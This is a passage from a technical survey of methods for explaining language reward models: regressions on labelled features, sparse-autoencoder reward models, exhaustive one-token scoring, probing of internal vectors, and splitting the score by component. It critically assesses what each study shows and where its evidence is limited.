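They then measured how often the language model that proposes features included the planted one among its suggestions. It could still suggest the affirmative opening when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How common the feature was mattered more. The language model did best when a good share of the sampled responses had the feature and a good share lacked it, because it can only compare the responses it sees. If 2% of responses contained a feature and the language model saw 16 of them, there would be a 72% chance that none had it. Wang and colleagues think that trying variations on earlier suggestions may help the search reach rarer features. This happened with triple spacing, which began as a suggestion about typing errors.

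The experiment has only ten trials in each condition, so its margins of error are wide. It also tests only the step that proposes features, so it does not show whether the later steps would confirm a planted preference or estimate its size correctly. Because Wang and colleagues added the bonus after the network had computed the score, the network never learned the preference. A preference learned from biased training data might be less consistent and might spread to related features.

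All three planted preferences also apply equally to every prompt. A harder test would include one that reverses depending on the prompt, such as a preference that gives lists a bonus of 2 points when the prompt asks for instructions and a penalty of half a point otherwise. The correct explanation would have to include this condition, and a method that averaged over prompts could miss the preference entirely.

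## Whole-model accounts of language reward models

Combining explanations of single judgements, as He and colleagues did for their list of 15 preferences, is one way to reach a global account of a language reward model. Researchers have also tried to describe whole models more directly. Some fit a regression to a model's scores, and some rebuild the model so that its last step is readable. Others score every possible answer to a narrow question, or examine the internal vectors that determine the score. Most of these accounts treat something as linear, but what that is differs from one to the next:

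| Account | What is linear | In which features | Over which inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | The score, approximately | 15 labelled properties of responses | One preference dataset |
| Readable last step | The score, exactly | Up to 65,536 internal features | Every input |
| Exhaustive scoring | Nothing | None needed | One-token answers to a few prompts |
| Probing | A prediction of human ratings | Entries of the final internal vector | Rated responses |
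| Splitting by component | The score, exactly | Outputs of the network's components | Every input |

### A regression on named features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, fitted a linear regression to the scores of an open reward model with 435 million parameters. They used both responses from each of 160,800 comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for properties such as being harmless, eloquent or a refusal. For a response $t$ in comparison $i$, the regression is

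$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the features do not explain. The constant $\alpha_i$ differs for each comparison, so it absorbs each prompt's arbitrary offset. With two responses per comparison, fitting this equation is equivalent to regressing the difference in scores on the difference in labels. A feature's coefficient therefore depends only on comparisons where the two responses differ in that feature.

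Revel and colleagues ran the regression on the reward model before and after training on this dataset. An earlier version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024), lists the coefficients for 15 features in its appendices, six of which appear below. The last column is the square of the after-training coefficient times the variance of the yes/no label, a rough estimate of how much each feature contributes to the variance of the scores.

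| Feature | Share of responses | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 92% | −0.85 | 2.09 | 0.33 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.9% | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.01 |
| Helpful | 74% | 0.79 | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| Eloquent | 30% | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Refusal | 5% | −0.12 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Coherent | 84% | 0.23 | −0.38 | 0.02 |

The comparison between the two versions is the most convincing part. The texts and labels are the same for both, and the harmlessness coefficient moved almost three points in the direction the training data should push it. Over the same training, the model's agreement with human choices rose from 57% to 74% of comparisons.

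Revel and colleagues do not report R², so it is unknown how much of the variation in scores the features leave unexplained. It can't be inferred from the small standard errors, since 321,600 responses are enough to measure even a tiny effect precisely. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, harmlessness would account for only about 8% of their variance, despite having the largest coefficient. GPT-4 Turbo also gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of comparisons, so in those cases the two properties that the dataset was meant to teach predict no difference in score.

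The coefficients are also hard to interpret one by one, probably because the labels overlap. Helpful and eloquent responses are usually coherent too, so the regression has to estimate the effect of coherence from unusual cases. This probably explains why the coefficient for coherence, taken literally, means that making a response incoherent would raise its score by 0.38. The researchers dropped a feature only if the others explained more than 80% of its variance, so the remaining features could still overlap substantially. Part of the coefficient for eloquence may also reflect length, which is not among the 15 features.

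In a test of how changes to the text affect the reward model, a small language model reworded 1% of the comparisons without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three points. Of the five features tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred response became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong response rose by roughly a tenth. Eloquence had a slightly larger coefficient than sentiment in the regression (0.81 against 0.77) but no detectable effect in this test.

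The labels are a further source of uncertainty. When the researchers had two other language models label a sample of the responses, their labels agreed well with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness, but on sentiment and eloquence they were in some cases uncorrelated. The regression therefore shows how the score relates to GPT-4 Turbo's eloquence labels, which may differ from a reader's judgment.

### Sparse autoencoders and a reward model built on one

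A regression requires someone to think of the properties first, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find features inside the network. Individual entries in the network's internal vectors rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, so the autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

Suppose the vectors have two entries and the set contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.8, 2.4) is 3 times the third direction, but writing it with the first two requires both. If texts about one topic keep producing vectors along (0.6, 0.8), that direction represents the topic better than either entry does.

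For an internal vector $x$, the calculation is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a strength for every direction, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one internal feature. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds up the chosen directions to get $\hat x$. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. It does not require the features to make sense to people, although many seem to.

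Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained autoencoders on vectors from halfway through Llama 3 language models. They used only the vector at the end of each sentence, hoping to find features that describe whole statements instead of single words. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each vector has 4,096 entries. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features, or 65,536, and at most 192 of them are active at once.

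They then built a reward model called SARM. It consists of the first half of the language model, the encoder, and one learned weight per internal feature:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Zhang and colleagues discarded the later layers and the decoder, then trained the model on 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The encoder stayed fixed during this training, but the layers below it kept changing, so a feature may no longer respond to the same text as before. The researchers labelled the features afterwards, so the labels at least describe the finished model.

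Like an ordinary language reward model, SARM is exactly linear only in its last step, but the quantities it adds up there should be easier to name. Half a language model still computes those quantities, so SARM is less readable than a reward learned as a tree or a program.

### Accuracy and changed weights

The readable last step did not reduce accuracy. The table compares SARM on RewardBench 2 with an ordinary reward model from Skywork, whose preference data SARM also used. The last column shows results for a version of SARM that starts with a random encoder instead of the autoencoder's.

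| Part of the benchmark | Skywork, 8B | SARM, 4B | SARM, random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.7 | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| Precise instructions | 40.6 | 42.5 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Safety | 94.2 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| Focus | 94.1 | 96.0 | 88.2 |
| Ties | 71.7 | 79.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 71.8 | 73.6 | 68.4 |

About 70% of SARM's advantage comes from the Ties part, which has questions with several equally good answers, and SARM did worse on factuality and safety. Still, matching Skywork's model with about half the parameters is impressive. Using a random encoder lowered accuracy by five points, to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features do help. But that is higher than ArmoRM's 66.5, and nobody would expect features from a random starting point to be readable, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

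Tests of smaller versions suggest that much of the performance depends on the uninterpretable layers below the encoder. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the average was 36 when the encoder took its input from layer 7, 63 at layer 14 and 64 at layer 21.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing one weight changes the scores as intended. They picked the internal feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other responses, taken together, hardly moved.

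Part of this result is guaranteed. Multiplying weight $w_i$ by $c$ changes every score by $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, so scores can change only for responses in which the feature is active. The test therefore shows where the feature is active, which seems to be mostly on the intended responses. But the large comparison group combined bad responses to safety prompts with all other responses, so a rise in the bad responses' scores would be hard to see. If those scores rose too, the change would do little to help the model choose safe responses over unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues tested only one feature and show the shifts as histograms, without giving their size.

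### An exact sum that is too long to read

The formula for SARM's score holds for every prompt and response, so it is a global account of the last step with an R² of 1. However, a person who spent one minute on each of the 65,536 weights would need 1,092 hours, or about 27 working weeks. Some features almost never activate and could be skipped, but the rest would still be far too many for anyone to keep in mind. Even a local explanation can have 192 terms, and a comparison of two responses can have 384.

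A shorter list might be enough if a few internal features accounted for most of the variance in the score. The top ten of 192 independent terms might account for nearly all of the variance if the contributions were very unequal, but would account for only 5% if they were equal. Nadaf proposes counting how many features it takes to explain most of the variance in existing reward models' scores on new responses, but has not yet run the experiment. In an existing model, the sum would also be approximate, because the autoencoder does not reproduce the internal vector perfectly and its errors carry over into the score. SARM avoids this problem because its score never uses the original vector.

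The labels introduce another approximation. GPT-4o wrote each label after reading texts that activate the feature, then graded the feature's consistency on the same texts. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but its first example is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." That sentence is polite but has no ethical content, so the feature may partly reward good manners. A sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

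A label can also name the topic of a text without indicating what the text says about it. In the conference version of *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the examples for a feature labelled "profanity" include "I made a decision to stop cussing." The feature apparently has a negative weight, so someone reading the label would expect the model to penalise swearing, but the model would also penalise a response about giving up swearing.

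SARM's score is exactly the sum of its features' contributions, but any account of it in words is approximate because each label is in effect a surrogate for its feature. A person or another model can measure a label's fidelity by using it to predict the feature's strength on new texts. If the contributions are independent and each label accounts for 60% of the variance in its feature, the sum that a reader can reconstruct from the labels explains only 60% of the variance in the score. Adding more features doesn't help, because each new label has its own error.

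### Every possible one-token answer

If the set of inputs is small enough, scoring every input gives a complete account of the model on that set without a formula. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

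The result for each model is a full table of its scores on this prompt, with no surrogate and no fitting error. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and another from the same developer gave its highest scores to "freedom" and "opportunity". The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the first model, and mostly fragments of code in the second. Some words for minority groups also scored near the bottom in both models. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear too often in the rejected responses of the training data.

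To compare the models with people, the researchers had the models score 7,530 things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked through 1.8 million comparisons. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models (agreement on about 78% of pairs) and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking (about 65%). "Universe" ranked first for people and about 320th for the models, while "Black people" ranked about 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Because the models also differ from each other, a global explanation of one may be a poor guide to another with a similar benchmark score.

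The wording of the question also mattered. Christian and colleagues repeated the test with "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and used published ratings of how positive or negative words are. Scores depended more on differences among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and nine for "best". For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal. The researchers compare this to how people pay more attention to good points when choosing an option and to bad points when rejecting one.

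Common words also tended to score higher. For "best", this was statistically significant in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is. For "worst", it was significant in eight after the same adjustment. The researchers suggest that reward models inherit a preference for common words from the language models they are built on.

These results cover only one-token answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, and scoring them all at 1,000 per second would take 190 days. Three-token answers would take more than 66,000 years. Christian and colleagues therefore searched for high-scoring longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens. In one model, the best single token was "LOVE", with a score of 4.6. Surrounding it with pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text, raised the score to 9.0. The complete table of one-token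 scores does not show this increase. Single words are also very different from the full responses used to train reward models, so their scores may be a poor guide to how a model judges normal text.

### What the internal vectors contain

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested whether reward models represent six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their benchmark, MRMBench, uses responses already rated for these properties. For each property, they kept the reward model fixed and trained a linear classifier to predict the rating from the model's final internal vector. The training sets had roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses and the test sets about 1,000. The easy version has two classes per property, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

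The best model in the main comparison averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, though no model was best on every property. A baseline built on the same Llama model reached 75.2% and 62.0%, so most of what the classifiers detected was also present in the baseline.

On the easy version, five models from several families scored exactly 90.9% for complexity. The most likely explanation is that their classifiers always predicted the more common class. If so, the classifiers extracted no information about complexity from the vectors, despite the high scores.

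A more basic limit is that a reward model can represent a property without using it. Suppose the internal vector has two entries, where the first equals the score and the second records harmlessness perfectly. A linear classifier on this vector would predict harmlessness with 100% accuracy, even though the score doesn't depend on the second entry. Probing models the rating as a linear function of the internal vector, which is different from modeling the score as a linear function of the ratings.

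Wang, Huo and colleagues offer evidence that their benchmark matters for training. They trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each one to train a language model. For every property, accuracy on the hard version had a correlation above 0.8 with the resulting language model's win rate, an estimate of how often people or a judge would prefer its responses. But more training data probably improves both, so the correlation doesn't show that the information the classifiers found improved the language models.

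The researchers also try to identify which properties a particular score relies on. For each property, they cluster internal vectors, then measure how far a new response's vector is from the cluster centres. They interpret a short distance as heavy reliance on that property. This doesn't follow, because the vector may be close to a centre in a direction that has no effect on the score. However, a long distance from every centre does seem to be a good sign that a response is unfamiliar and its score unreliable. When the researchers left these distant samples out of training, the language model's win rate rose from about 57% to 62.5%, while leaving out the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

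### Splitting the score by component

Nadaf avoids the gap between representing and using a property by working with the score itself. In the networks that *reward-lens* covers, the final internal vector is the sum of the input's initial vector and the outputs of all the network's components. Because the output layer is linear, the score splits exactly into one contribution per component:

$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{j} w \cdot c_j + b$$

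Here $w$ is the list of weights in the output layer, $h_0$ the initial vector, $c_j$ the output of component $j$, and $b$ a constant. An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers has 64 components, two per layer. The sum is exact, like SARM's, and short enough to read.

Its weakness is that the contributions don't predict what happens when someone changes a component, as Nadaf's negative rank correlations showed. The sum counts each component's direct contribution but ignores its effect on later components. For example, suppose an early component outputs 1, a later one doubles that and outputs 2, and the score is the total, 3. The contributions are 1 and 2, so the later component looks more important. But removing the early component's output lowers the score by 3, since the later one then has nothing to double, while removing the later one's output lowers it by only 2.

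The same thing happened in a Skywork reward model, on a comparison about helpfulness. A component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points. But when Nadaf swapped each component's activity between the better and the worse response, a component in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points. Nadaf ran this test on only three comparisons per model, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the mechanism applies to any network whose later layers depend on its earlier ones.

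Nadaf also looked for directions in the internal vector that correspond to concepts, by comparing pairs of contrasting texts. Adding more of a concept's direction to the Skywork model's vector raised the score almost linearly. This happened for both confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, so the two directions probably share something else, such as fluent writing. In a separate test with edited texts, the same model gave lower scores to more confident responses. That test used only two pairs, but it is a reason not to trust a direction's name until someone has changed the corresponding property in real text.

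### Measuring interactions

The one-token experiments show an interaction between prompt and answer that a linear account in named features would miss. If a score were the sum of one term for the prompt and one for the answer, every prompt would rank the answers in the same order. Christian and colleagues found instead that positive words score higher when the question asks for the best thing and negative words when it asks for the worst. The two rankings are not exact opposites, since code fragments scored badly on both prompts and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. A regression like the one in *SEAL*, with a single coefficient for sentiment, averages the effect of sentiment over both kinds of prompt.

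Some reward models have interactions in their design. ArmoRM scores a response on 19 objectives and combines the results with weights that depend on the prompt, so the same gain on one objective can be worth more for one prompt than for another. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, go further and give the interactions their own term. Their reward is

$$r = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \psi \cdot (h \odot f)$$

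where $h$ is the internal vector for the text and $f$ lists four measured features: length, toxicity, whether the response is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The last term combines entries of $h$ with those features, so the effect of a refusal can depend on the rest of the text. On the same Anthropic dataset that Revel and colleagues used, Oprea and Bâra report that the four features have weak effects by themselves, but that their interactions influence the learned preferences. Adding the features raised the best result on a standard measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses (ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from below 0.74 to 0.84.

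This improvement does not measure the effect of the interactions, because the planned comparisons add the features one at a time or all together and never remove only the interaction term. The weights in that term would also be hard to interpret because they link each named feature to the unnamed entries of an internal vector. They could show that the effect of refusing varies, but not when refusing helps.

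The test that Rusu and colleagues used for smaller rewards would give a more readable answer. An experimenter could write a refusal and a compliant response to a harmful request, do the same for a harmless request, and compute

$$\Delta^2 R = \big[R(\text{refuse}) - R(\text{comply})\big]_{\text{harmful}} - \big[R(\text{refuse}) - R(\text{comply})\big]_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each prompt's arbitrary offset cancels within its bracket. If refusing adds 3 points for the harmful request and subtracts 3 for the harmless one, the interaction is 6, while the average effect of refusing is 0. Repeating this over many requests, with rewrites that change as little else as possible, would show how far the single refusal coefficient of 0.61 in *SEAL* can be trusted.
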